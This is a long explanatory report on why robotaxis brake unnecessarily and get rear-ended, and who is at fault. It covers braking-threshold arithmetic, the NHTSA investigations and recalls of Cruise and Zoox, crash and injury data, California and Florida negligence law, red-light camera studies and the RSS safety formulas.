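This assumes that braking always prevents the first collision and that not braking never causes the second. Neither assumption is quite true, but the simple version is enough to show the main effect.

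The following numbers are invented. Suppose hitting the object would do 100 times as much harm as being hit from behind, which is reasonable if the object may be a pedestrian and the rear-end crash would probably only dent a bumper. Suppose also that one hard stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end crash, so *q* is 0.001. Braking is then worthwhile if *p* is greater than 0.001 ÷ 100, or 1 in 100,000.

At that threshold, 99,999 of every 100,000 stops are unnecessary. This applies only to borderline cases, since most of a robotaxi's braking is for red lights, queues and other obvious reasons. Those borderline stops are the ones a human driver would not have made, and the ones that surprise the driver behind.

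If a robotaxi makes one of these borderline stops every 2,000 miles, it makes 500 per million miles. With *q* at 0.001, those stops lead to 0.5 rear-end crashes and prevent only 0.005 collisions with whatever was in front. At those rates, the fleet would prevent one serious collision every 200 million miles, which is more than all of Waymo's driverless miles through 2025, and would be hit from behind 100 times over the same distance.

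Under the rule, that is an even trade, because the one serious collision would have done as much harm as the 100 minor ones. But the crash records would include the 100 rear-end crashes and not the collision that was prevented. A fleet that brakes exactly as often as it should could therefore appear to brake far too often.

#### What if the software ignores the driver behind?

If a planner (the part of the software that chooses the maneuver) leaves out the second term, the right-hand side of the rule becomes zero, and any hazard with a probability above zero justifies a hard stop. The developer would then have to set some other limit, such as passenger comfort, to keep the car moving at all.

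Suppose this planner brakes every 200 miles instead of every 2,000. It makes 4,500 extra stops per million miles, which lead to 4.5 extra rear-end crashes. Each extra stop had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being needed, so together they prevent fewer than 0.045 collisions with something in front. Even if each of those collisions is counted as 100 times as bad as a rear-end crash, the extra braking does more harm than good.

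Researchers sometimes leave out the risk from false braking to keep their calculations manageable. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) treats false braking as an annoyance that does not affect safety, then acknowledges that an unneeded stop can injure the people inside and cause a crash with a following vehicle. It suggests modeling how far back other vehicles are, how they brake and how much harm results at different impact speeds, all of which are needed to estimate the risk.

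Ignoring the traffic behind causes a more serious problem that averages don't show. The planner brakes just as readily with a motorcycle right behind it as on an empty road. The threshold changes enormously when *q* is set separately for each situation. These numbers are also invented.

| What is behind the robotaxi | Chance of being hit if it brakes hard (*q*) | Harm of hitting the object, relative to being hit from behind | Brake hard if *p* exceeds |
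|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Does not matter | 0 |
| A car at an average distance | 0.001 | 100 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| A car following very closely | 0.2 | 100 times | 1 in 500 |
| A motorcycle following very closely | 0.2 | 2 times | 1 in 10 |

The motorcycle changes both numbers. A rider who hits the back of a car can be badly hurt, so the rear-end crash is no longer a minor one. With the child at the curb and a *p* of 2%, the rule says to brake hard in front of the tailgating car but not in front of the tailgating motorcycle. (A real planner could also slow gently, which lowers *q* and still leaves less distance to cover if the child does run out.)

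Robotaxi companies don't publish the weights their planners use. Berge and colleagues think it plausible that manufacturers prefer a low threshold for braking, for safety and to limit their liability. A company also has less reason to worry about rear-end crashes if the driver behind usually gets the blame, a legal question that the next section covers.

#### How many false alarms does it take?

Besides choosing the threshold, a developer can reduce unneeded braking by making the software better at telling hazards from harmless things. Berge and colleagues describe both approaches with signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze decisions based on noisy evidence. Harmless things and hazards each produce a range of alarm levels, which form two overlapping bell curves. The car brakes when the alarm level exceeds the threshold. The distance between the centers of the curves in standard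 deviations, called *d′*, measures how well the system tells the two apart.

In their hypothetical example, *d′* is 1.65. With these sensors, a car set to miss only 1% of hazards brakes for 75% of harmless things. If the developer raises the threshold until the car brakes for only 1% of harmless things, it misses 75% of hazards. By the same formula, no threshold gets both error rates down to 1% unless *d′* is at least about 4.65.

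Even that might not be enough, because real hazards are rare. If only one in 10,000 things the car evaluates is a real hazard, a system that misses 1% of hazards and brakes for 1% of harmless things would brake for about 100 harmless things for every hazard.

Simulations of actual braking software show the same trade-off. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a backup emergency brake that activates when the main driving system has failed to react. When something crossed the car's path, the brake caught 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and missed the other 24.2%. It also braked in 799 (1.12%) of 71,497 cases where there was no need.

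Even a 1.12% error rate could cause repeated false alarms in a city, where a car encounters a lot of crossing traffic. If the car met one comparable harmless crossing per mile (an invented figure), it would make an unneeded emergency stop about every 90 miles. The designers kept the rate this low by making the brake wait until several consecutive sensor scans agreed. They accepted the missed collisions because they expect the main system to handle most hazards that stay visible that long.

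The trade-off looks much worse in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tests software that warns when a planned path is likely to lead to a collision. With one false alarm every two minutes, even the monitor the paper highlights detected only 34% to 54% of collision episodes. Detecting 71% to 84% meant a false alarm every 30 seconds, which is too often for any taxi service. But the four research planners it monitored were far worse than the software in a commercial robotaxi, producing a plan that led to a collision every 26 to 45 seconds. The monitor also did not control the brakes.

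### The investigations of Cruise and Zoox

The numbers so far were either invented or came from simulations. The best evidence from real streets comes from two NHTSA investigations, both of which ended in recalls.

#### Cruise

NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in December 2022 after reports of three crashes, two of which injured someone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary by its Office of Defects Investigation, estimates the fleet at 242 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) says that in all three crashes, a safety driver was at the wheel and the software had braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind.

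Few human drivers would brake for that reason, because braking makes the person behind more likely to hit them. Cruise gave three possible causes. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the car's sensors could become less precise when that person was very near, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead unrelated to the follower.

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency had analyzed 7,632 hard-braking events by the time it closed the investigation in August 2024, and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of those crashes involved a vulnerable road user (someone not enclosed in a vehicle, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist) and resulted in injury. The fleet covered by the recall had grown to 1,194 cars. The agency also reviewed cases where Cruise cars had become stuck in the road and found that none had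 led to a crash or injury.

Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about 1.3 per 1,000, which is close to the invented *q* of 0.001 but measures something different. NHTSA counted events by how hard the car braked, whether or not it had a good reason, and many of them probably happened with nobody close behind. It counted only crashes that were reported and that it thought Cruise had contributed to. The chance of a crash when a Cruise car braked hard with a motorcycle a few meters behind must have been much higher than the average.

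Cruise agreed to the recall but did not agree with NHTSA's conclusion. It identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the problem, and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It had already updated the software that handles perception, prediction and planning, and NHTSA accepted Cruise's data showing that hard braking had become less frequent.

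Cruise and NHTSA could both be right. A fleet can brake unexpectedly less often than humans overall and still have a fault that makes its cars brake when someone is coming up fast behind them. Cruise's recall report doesn't include the human data Cruise used for the comparison, so outsiders can't check how similar the roads were or whether unexpected braking was defined the same way in both data sets.

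#### Zoox

The Zoox investigation began with two crashes in April 2024, both involving cars with a safety driver on board. On April 24, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. On April 28, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox and moved from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision, the car braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit it. Both accounts are from Zoox.

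NHTSA noted in its *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) that neither cyclist nor motorcyclist was ahead of the Zoox when it began to brake. The agency was concerned that people behind the car could not reasonably anticipate such braking. A driver or rider who looks past the Zoox to see whether it will have to stop sees an open road. Automated shuttles in Oslo had a similar problem years earlier, often braking unnecessarily when cyclists overtook them, according to research that Berge and colleagues cite.

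The letter also asked Zoox for its monthly mileage in each area and the number of times its software had braked harder than 0.4 g, or 3.9 meters per second squared. With those figures, one could calculate how often a Zoox brakes hard per mile, with and without a safety driver. NHTSA's public closing summary includes neither. (The threshold is also fairly low: the surprised driver in the earlier example could cope with harder braking than that.)

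In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles because of two braking faults. One could make the car brake too hard at a light that had just turned green if a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). NHTSA said the other could make the car brake when a motorcyclist rapidly approached from behind. By then, the agency had found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

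Zoox had updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless ones that November. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after April 28 or ever occurred in its driverless robotaxis. Its preliminary view was that the two problems weren't safety defects, because the situations were rare and the harm was minor. It filed the recall voluntarily in light of NHTSA's position.

The rarity of rear-end crashes is a better reason than low severity for a planner to give them little weight. Every Zoox collision that NHTSA counted involved someone who was not in a car, and most caused injuries. A planner with weights based on the usual picture of a rear-end crash, in which a car dents the robotaxi's bumper at low speed, would underestimate the harm to a motorcyclist.

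#### A contrast from Tesla

Hard braking doesn't always lead to crashes. NHTSA also investigated unexpected braking in human-driven 2021 and 2022 Teslas that were using adaptive cruise control. The agency recorded about 25,900 incidents but no crashes, and closed the case without requiring action.

The difference may come from how the incidents were counted, since owners can complain about slowdowns too mild for Cruise to have counted as hard braking. A Tesla driver can also press the accelerator as soon as the car brakes for no reason, which a passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't do. Either way, *q* varies too much between vehicles and situations to safely apply one system's value to another.

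### Cummings's analysis

Cummings makes a broader claim than NHTSA. She argues that unneeded braking is a common failure of self-driving cars and a major reason other drivers run into them. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), she examined more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California between December 2021 and November 2023. In nearly half, another vehicle had hit the self-driving car from behind. She concluded that about half of the crashes involved a self-driving car detecting something that wasn't there, and 10% resulted from a failure to detect a real object.

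Her analysis addresses a weakness in the companies' reports, in which they often blame the driver behind for not paying attention. If a car stops for no reason in moving traffic, inattention is at most half the explanation for the crash. The Cruise and Zoox recalls confirm that at least some of these crashes happened after the software braked when it shouldn't have.

Her claim that robotaxis braked for nonexistent objects in about half of the crashes is much harder to justify than the claim that they did so in some. Showing this for any crash requires the car's sensor data or at least a video, and the public crash reports contain neither. A car that braked and was then hit may have braked for a phantom object, but it may also have braked for a cyclist the report doesn't mention or stopped cautiously for a pedestrian who stayed on the curb. Some cars in such reports were waiting at a light.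 The proportion of crashes she attributes to nonexistent objects is also suspiciously close to the proportion in which the car was hit from behind, and being hit from behind is not in itself evidence that the car braked for a nonexistent object.

Cummings also says that self-driving cars have about twice the human rate of rear-end crashes, but in Land Line's account this compares the share of crashes that were rear-end, not rates per mile. She calculated rates per mile for all kinds of crashes together. Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, Cruise about 3,000 and Zoox about 4,000, compared with 224 for average human drivers and nearly 1,400 for drivers working for services such as Uber. These rates don't show how often cars were hit from behind, and Land Line points out that the differences between them were not statistically significant.

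Her data also end in 2023, before Cruise and Zoox released the software updates that completed their recalls. The data are evidence that unneeded braking was a problem then, but weaker evidence of how common it is now.

### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on workplace-injury records it had obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The records listed at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test cars during 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

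Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries to those drivers in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes at least two other cases in which the car braked hard without any clear cause. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, sometimes for road debris that didn't exist.

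Some of the stops happened because an internal problem made the self-driving system shut down completely. Drivers call this a "nogo" event, and it can make the car stop suddenly. This kind of braking doesn't come from misjudging the road at any of the four steps from detection to maneuver, and a driver behind can't anticipate it by watching the traffic.

Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and that its cars have driven tens of millions of miles with human operators. Zoox said it takes injuries to its workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the reported injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven in testing.

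Twenty-four injuries is a small number over so many miles, as both companies say, but it is a poor measure of how often the cars brake hard unnecessarily, because most hard stops don't injure anyone wearing a seat belt. For each stop that did, there were probably many that a test driver just found unpleasant.

These injuries are in one way better evidence about braking than crash reports, because they can happen on an empty road and so don't depend on whether a driver behind was following too closely or looking at a phone. A stop that gives the person inside whiplash is probably also hard enough that a car close behind could hit the robotaxi.

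They come from test operation, though, so they show only that unneeded hard braking was still happening in 2025, after both recalls, not how often a driverless robotaxi with paying passengers brakes that way. To show that, the companies would have to publish how often their driverless cars brake hard, how often that braking was unneeded, and how close the vehicle behind was each time.

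## If the robotaxi obeyed the law, who is at fault?

In a rear-end collision, American courts usually start by suspecting the driver behind. That driver can sometimes shift part of the blame to the car in front, which is easier if a robotaxi braked for no good reason. A robotaxi can be partly at fault even if it broke no traffic rule.

### The duty to keep a safe distance

Section 21703 of California's Vehicle Code forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed, the traffic and the state of the road (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*). Florida, where Waymo also carries passengers, uses the same phrase in its statute (Florida Senate, *Following too closely*, 2025). Neither law sets a distance. *Ask Trooper Steve* (2026), a traffic column from the Orlando television station WKMG, says the test in Florida is whether the driver can stop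 without hitting the vehicle ahead.

In California courts, hitting the car ahead is not quite proof of having followed it too closely. Sullivan wrote in the *Beck v. Kessler* (1965) opinion that a rear-end collision generally allows a jury to infer that the driver behind was negligent, and that driver then owes some explanation. In *Beck*, a man who had been drinking beer drove into the back of a taxi stopped at a red light in San Francisco, on a clear night with nothing blocking his view. The trial judge ruled that he was liable and left the jury little but the damages to decide, and the appeals court agreed. But Sullivan also listed six earlier cases in which the car in front had stopped suddenly, and in all six the evidence left room to find that the driver behind had done nothing wrong.

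One such driver won in Kerrigan's opinion in *McCown v. Berry Construction, Inc.* (1970). He was driving a pickup truck at low speed behind a Cadillac, in which a state examiner was giving the car's 73-year-old owner a driving test. He glanced in his mirror, looked forward again and found that the Cadillac had suddenly stopped. He had seen no signal. The jury cleared him. At one point he had been 15 to 20 feet behind at 15 to 25 mph, a gap of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. At the short end of that range, a driver has almost no chance of reacting to an emergency stop, yet the appeals court declined to rule that he had automatically been following too closely.

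Florida's rule is tougher on the driver behind. Its courts presume that this driver's negligence was the only cause of the crash, and unless someone rebuts this with evidence, the driver in front wins without a jury hearing the case. In *Birge v. Charron* (2012), the Florida Supreme Court explained that the presumption "arises out of necessity", because people hit from behind seldom know why it happened. Once there is evidence that the driver in front was also negligent, the presumption no longer applies and a jury weighs both drivers' conduct.

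That reasoning doesn't suit robotaxis well. A robotaxi has rear-facing sensors, and its operator has a record of what the software detected and how hard the car braked. The human driver behind it usually knows only that the car stopped. The presumption was meant to help the party with less information, but here it may help the robotaxi's operator, which has more.

States also differ in how much weight they give a sudden stop. In one case, a New York appeals court held that a stop "for no apparent reason" did not by itself rebut the inference that the driver behind was at fault, according to the New York Appellate Digest.

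### Where lawful braking ends

California has two rules that a robotaxi might violate by braking unexpectedly. One, section 22109 in FindLaw's text, forbids stopping or suddenly slowing "without first giving an appropriate signal" to the driver immediately behind, if there is an opportunity to give one. The California DMV's *California Quick Reference Drivers Handbook* says drivers can signal with the vehicle's lights or by hand, so a car with working brake lights will normally comply. Florida's version of the rule, in FindLaw's *When signal required*, is nearly identical.

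Section 22109 doesn't require a good reason for braking, so a robotaxi that makes an emergency stop for a plastic bag, with its brake lights on, probably doesn't violate it. But a California Highway Patrol sergeant told ABC7's *Know the Road with the CHP* that braking on purpose because someone is tailgating could violate the section. Cruise's software sometimes braked in response to people coming up quickly behind. From the following car, that looks much like deliberate braking at a tailgater, although it wasn't meant as a punishment.

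The other rule, section 22400, forbids drivers from blocking the normal and reasonable movement of traffic by driving too slowly or stopping completely. FindLaw's text makes an exception for a stop that is "necessary for safe operation or in compliance with law". Stopping at a red light or for a child in the road clearly qualifies. A stop for a bag is harder to defend because it wasn't necessary, even if the software calculated that it was. But in many hard-braking events the car never stops completely, and a stop of a second or two may not block traffic in the sense the legislature intended. The section applies much more clearly to a robotaxi stranded in a lane than to one that brakes and drives on.

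#### Breaking no rule and still being negligent

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and a driver can do that without violating the traffic code. In the Florida case, Crystal Charron was a passenger on a motorcycle behind Warren Birge's car. According to her side's evidence, the motorcycle was following at a reasonable distance when Birge, doing 35 mph on an open road with no traffic or signals in the way, slammed on his brakes for no objective reason. The motorcycle flipped over as its driver tried to avoid him. The lower courts had disagreed about whether such a case should reach a jury, and the Florida Supreme Court ruled that it should. Braking suddenly without a reason could be negligent even if Birge had broken no signaling rule.

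Breaking a traffic law doesn't automatically put a driver at fault either. The judge in the driving-test case told the jury that breaking the signaling rule was negligence unless the driver had done what a prudent person trying to obey the law would do. Any negligence mattered only if it had helped cause the injury.

It matters a lot whether the driver in front had a reason to brake. *The Front to Back of the Rear-End Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*, by the law firm RumbergerKirk, describes a 2011 Florida case in which a driver stopped suddenly at an intersection to avoid someone running a red light, and the car behind hit her. A jury cleared the driver behind, but an appeals court in effect overturned the verdict, because a following driver should expect a sudden stop in those circumstances. In the California case *Pacific Greyhound Lines v. Querner*, a bus with working stop lights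 slowed to about 15 mph for a car coming onto the highway, and a truck ran into it. The appeals court found that these facts supported an inference that the truck driver was negligent.

#### Dividing the blame

Under comparative negligence, a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault and reduces each party's compensation by that party's share. In an invented example, a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and a tailgating driver hits it. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the robotaxi company and 70% to the driver. The driver's car needs $20,000 of repairs, and the robotaxi, which has expensive sensors, needs $50,000. In California, the driver can recover 30% of $20,000, or $6,000, from the company, and the company can recover 70% of $50,000, or $35,000, from the driver.

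Florida used the same system when its Supreme Court decided Charron's case, but since 2023 a person who bears more than half of the fault for their own harm generally recovers nothing there. The driver in the example would get no money and still owe the $35,000, so they would have little reason to spend money proving that the robotaxi braked for a bag. An injured passenger in the following car would have a better claim because they would bear none of the fault.

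A company can be partly at fault for a rear-end crash even if its vehicle had been stopped for some time. A truck driver for the grocery chain Ralphs had stopped off the roadway beside Interstate 10 to eat a snack when another driver veered off the freeway and hit the back of his trailer. The California Supreme Court let stand a finding that Ralphs was 10% at fault.

All of these cases involve human drivers. A court judging a robotaxi would have to decide what counts as reasonable care for software. An injured person could also argue that the software was a defective product. The dispute would then be about how the company designed the system rather than one moment of braking.

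### Which crashes fit "no rule violated"

Many robotaxi crashes fit the usual presumption that the driver behind is at fault. In one report to NHTSA, Waymo describes a robotaxi that was waiting at a red light when a car hit it from behind hard enough for an airbag to deploy. In another, a robotaxi was standing in a queue for a red light when a car that had already stopped directly behind it drove forward into it. Both robotaxis had obeyed the law, and the driver in the second crash can't have been surprised by the robotaxi's stop, having already stopped behind it.

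The San Mateo crash also fits, because California drivers must treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign. The Los Angeles crash probably fits too, because California drivers may enter an intersection on yellow, and braking for a cyclist is necessary for safe operation.

| What the robotaxi did | Did it break a California traffic rule? | Could it share the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Waited at a red light or in the queue for one | No | Very unlikely |
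| Stopped where the traffic lights were out | No | Unlikely |
| Braked for a cyclist crossing its path | No | Unlikely |
| Slowed for a pedestrian who stayed on the curb | Probably not | Possibly, if it braked much harder than the risk justified |
| Braked hard for something that wasn't there | Not clearly, if its brake lights worked | Yes |
| Stayed stopped in a traffic lane for no safety reason | Yes, if it blocked traffic | Yes |

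Most of the crashes behind the Cruise and Zoox recalls belong in the second-to-last row. No law required the robotaxis to brake, so it would be wrong to say they were hit because they obeyed the law. But it's also hard to name a rule they broke. California's traffic code barely addresses whether a driver had a reason to brake, so "no rule violated" is a low standard for braking.

The positions of the cars don't always show who is at fault, either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that cut off a Waymo and, when the Waymo stopped, backed into it twice. Although the Waymo was behind the SUV, a court would not blame it for following too closely.

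### What the law requires and what drivers do

People usually worry that robotaxis follow the law too strictly, not that they react to objects that aren't there. Four law-abiding habits come up most often, and their risks are quite different.

The law requires a complete stop at a stop sign, but many drivers roll through. A driver who expects the robotaxi ahead to roll through will also be moving slowly, so any crash is likely to be minor. Stopping fully instead of rolling leads to a crash only if the following driver is unusually close or already looking elsewhere.

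Turning right on red is similar, but a second stop adds a risk. The robotaxi must stop first, and then it may creep forward until its sensors have a clear view of the cross traffic. If it pauses again, a driver behind who is already looking left may run into it. Human drivers often pause this way too, so the important question is whether robotaxis do it more often or at stranger moments.

Speeds are higher at yellow lights, and a robotaxi may stop at some that human drivers would run through because it reacts faster, even if its rules and tolerance for risk are the same as theirs. In California, a yellow light warns that red is coming but doesn't itself forbid drivers to enter the intersection. Suppose a robotaxi is 30 meters from the stop line at 30 mph when the light turns yellow. If its software reacts in half a second, it can stop at the line by braking at about 3.9 meters per second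 squared, which is firm but manageable. A human who takes a full second to react would have to brake at about 5.4, and would probably drive through instead.

The driver behind in that example also shares some of the fault. Following 16 meters behind a 5-meter robotaxi, that driver would reach the line 3.8 seconds after the light turned yellow. On many 30 mph streets, the light would already be red by then.

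Keeping to the speed limit is the least likely of the four to surprise anyone. A car doing 35 mph among others doing 42 is a nuisance, but the drivers behind can see well in advance that they are catching up. It is also legal, because section 22400 exempts slower driving that complies with the law. The danger is indirect. An impatient driver may follow too closely to stop in time if the robotaxi later brakes for something else.

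How big a mismatch each habit creates depends on how local people drive, so a robotaxi that learned its habits in one city may drive unusually by the standards of another.

### Red-light cameras

Red-light cameras provide some evidence on what happens when human drivers start to obey a rule more strictly. The cameras photograph cars that enter an intersection on red, and the owners get a fine. If stricter stopping causes rear-end crashes, those crashes should increase where cameras are installed.

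The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) tested this at 132 intersections in seven jurisdictions in California, Maryland and North Carolina. Cities tend to install cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and crash counts at those intersections often fall even without a camera, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers estimated how many crashes would have happened without a camera and compared that estimate with the actual count. They used a method called empirical Bayes, which combines each intersection's own crash record with the records of similar intersections.

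| | Expected without cameras | Observed with cameras | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −24.6% |
| Right-angle crashes with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −15.7% |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +14.9% |
| Rear-end crashes with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24.0% |

Crashes caused by running a red light are typically right-angle crashes, so the drop in these crashes suggests that fewer drivers ran red lights. The cameras prevented about 379 right-angle crashes and added about 375 rear-end crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in rear-end crashes is about 9% to 21%. For rear-end crashes with injuries, it is much wider, at about 1% to 47%.

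Rear-end crashes rose in all seven jurisdictions, by 7% to 38%, though only two of the increases were clearly distinguishable from chance on their own. Most earlier studies had also found increases, but the researchers thought most of those studies were too flawed to rely on.

The cameras still saved a net $39,000 to $50,000 per intersection per year, depending on whether the estimate included crashes without injuries. They prevented more injury crashes than they added, and a right-angle injury crash cost about $64,000 on average in 2001 dollars, compared with about $54,000 for a rear-end one.

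A plausible explanation is that drivers brake hard to avoid a fine and the people behind them don't expect it. Roads & Bridges' *Red-light cameras cut crash costs, study shows* describes drivers struggling to stop in time. But the study counted crashes and did not record braking, so the researchers did not observe this behavior.

For robotaxis, the study is good evidence that more lawful driving can produce more rear-end crashes, but it is a poor guide to how many. Software designed to always stop can brake earlier and more gently than a person who notices a camera at the last moment, which would make the robotaxi's effect smaller. But at an intersection with a camera, the driver behind also has a reason to stop, because they face the same fine. Drivers behind a robotaxi at an intersection without a camera don't have that extra reason, which could make its stops more surprising.

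### Turning the duty into a formula

Engineers need a more exact standard than "reasonable and prudent". In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of definitions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted to express the legal duty of care mathematically, so that a self-driving car would never cause a crash, though it could still be involved in one.

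RSS formalizes five common-sense rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when others don't yield. It must be careful where it can't see well, and it must avoid any crash it can without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. The follower travels at speed *v* and the lead car at speed *u*. The follower takes time *t* to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating at a rate *c* during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the lead car brakes at a rate of at most *a*. The gap must be at least

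*v* × *t* + ½ × *c* × *t*² + (*v* + *c* × *t*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*a*)

or zero if this comes out negative. With no acceleration and equal speeds, this is the stopping formula from earlier in a more cautious setting, because *b* is now the weakest braking to expect from the follower and *a* the strongest to expect from the car ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that two cars are traveling at 30 mph, with a response time of 1.5 seconds, acceleration of 1 meter per second squared, and braking rates of 5 meters per second squared for the follower and 8 for the lead car. The minimum gap is then about 32 meters, or 2.4 seconds. The driver in the earlier examples was following at half that gap, 1.2 seconds, as many people do.

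The required gap depends heavily on the values used in the formula. It would grow to 43 meters if the follower had to allow for the lead car stopping instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if everyone left that much room. They want regulators to set the values, since these define what drivers may assume about each other.

They proved that a follower who keeps the minimum gap, and brakes as required whenever the gap gets too short, will never hit the car ahead as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *a*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that mix software decisions with physical motion, to prove the same kind of result for cars moving along a lane.

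#### Why a car that satisfies RSS can still get hit

The proof rules out a rear-end collision only if the driver behind follows the rule. A robotaxi using RSS controls the gap ahead of it but not the gap behind, where a driver may be following at half the required distance while reading a text message. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway, which cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can ensure absolute safety through its own behavior alone.

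They also considered requiring the front car to speed up a little when someone approaches quickly from behind, but decided against it. That duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead, and the software would then have to consider all the surrounding vehicles together instead of one at a time, which makes the mathematics much harder. The choice is understandable for a proof, but it leaves out the traffic behind, and the same omission makes a planner brake too readily.

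RSS also assigns blame differently from a Florida jury. Its formula doesn't include the lead car's reason for braking. If a robotaxi braked for a plastic bag, but no harder than *a*, a follower who had failed to keep the minimum gap would be responsible. Under comparative negligence, a jury could assign the robotaxi part of the fault. The full RSS model may be less lenient toward the robotaxi than the formula, since it requires followers to be ready for "unexpected, yet reasonable, braking", and its rule against avoidable crashes arguably covers a robotaxi that could have carried on safely.

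The Mobileye researchers wrote that overly defensive driving would inevitably confuse human drivers and block traffic, and they made avoiding it one of the goals of RSS. A robotaxi that brakes at every faint possibility of danger may satisfy the minimum-gap formula but fail to meet that goal.

### Traffic violations without a driver

Until recently, California police had no good way to deal with a driverless car that broke a traffic rule, because the state's citations were for drivers. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that new rules would close this gap. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company.

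The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows the officer to leave the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hand it to whoever the company sends to the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving posed a danger of injury and marked the notice for priority review. A company that fails to do so may have its driverless permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

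The notice carries no fine, according to the car website Wheelfront. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates, decides what the company has to fix, and can act against its permit if the company can't fix it. Action against the permit could be a much bigger threat than a traffic ticket to a fleet that runs the same software in every car.

Police notices will probably do little about unneeded braking, because an officer has to observe the violation and most hard stops are over in seconds. Even an officer who saw one would struggle to say which rule it broke if the brake lights came on. Officers are more likely to issue notices for illegal turns and blocked lanes.

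## Were early self-driving test cars hit from behind more often?

Between 2014 and early 2020, self-driving test cars in California were rear-ended almost five times as often per mile as ordinary cars nationwide. Much of that gap comes from where the companies tested. On similar roads, Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was not clearly higher than that of human drivers. Cruise's rate in San Francisco was far higher than any human rate researchers could find for comparison.

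Early self-driving test cars had a trained human at the wheel. California was the obvious place to study them because companies there had to report their collisions and, each year, the number of miles their software had driven. Anyone could therefore calculate a collision rate, but finding a fair human rate to compare it with was much harder.

### The early comparisons

*A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) covered three companies but only 11 crashes. Google drove 99% of the 1.2 million miles and had all 11 crashes. The self-driving cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.9 for human drivers, or 4.1 after the researchers adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. The 95% confidence intervals for the self-driving rate (4.5–16.3) and the adjusted human rate (3.5–4.7) overlapped, so the researchers could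 not rule out that the self-driving cars crashed less often. The human rate was also too low because it counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles.

They also wrote that self-driving cars "were rear-ended 1.5 times more often" than conventional ones, but this figure compares shares of crashes. Eight of the 11 self-driving car crashes (73%) were rear-end, compared with 48% of human drivers' collisions with other vehicles. Wieczner (2015) repeated the claim as "50% more often" in the Fortune article *Study*, under a headline that self-driving cars crash five times as much as regular ones.

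In the same data, the test cars were hit from behind eight times in 1.2 million miles, or roughly 6.6 times per million miles. The human figures work out to about 0.6 rear-end crashes per million miles, or 1.3 if drivers leave rear-end crashes unreported as often as other crashes. The gap in rates was therefore much larger than 50%, but any ratio is unreliable because it compares only eight crashes on city streets with a national average that includes rural highways.

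Schoettle suggested a cause to Government Technology, saying that drivers who recognized Google's cars wanted to get in front of them because the cars might be overly cautious and stop unexpectedly. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at 12 crashes and blamed the other driver for 11. They attributed most of those 11 to those drivers expecting the self-driving car to behave differently, though the crash reports can't confirm that.

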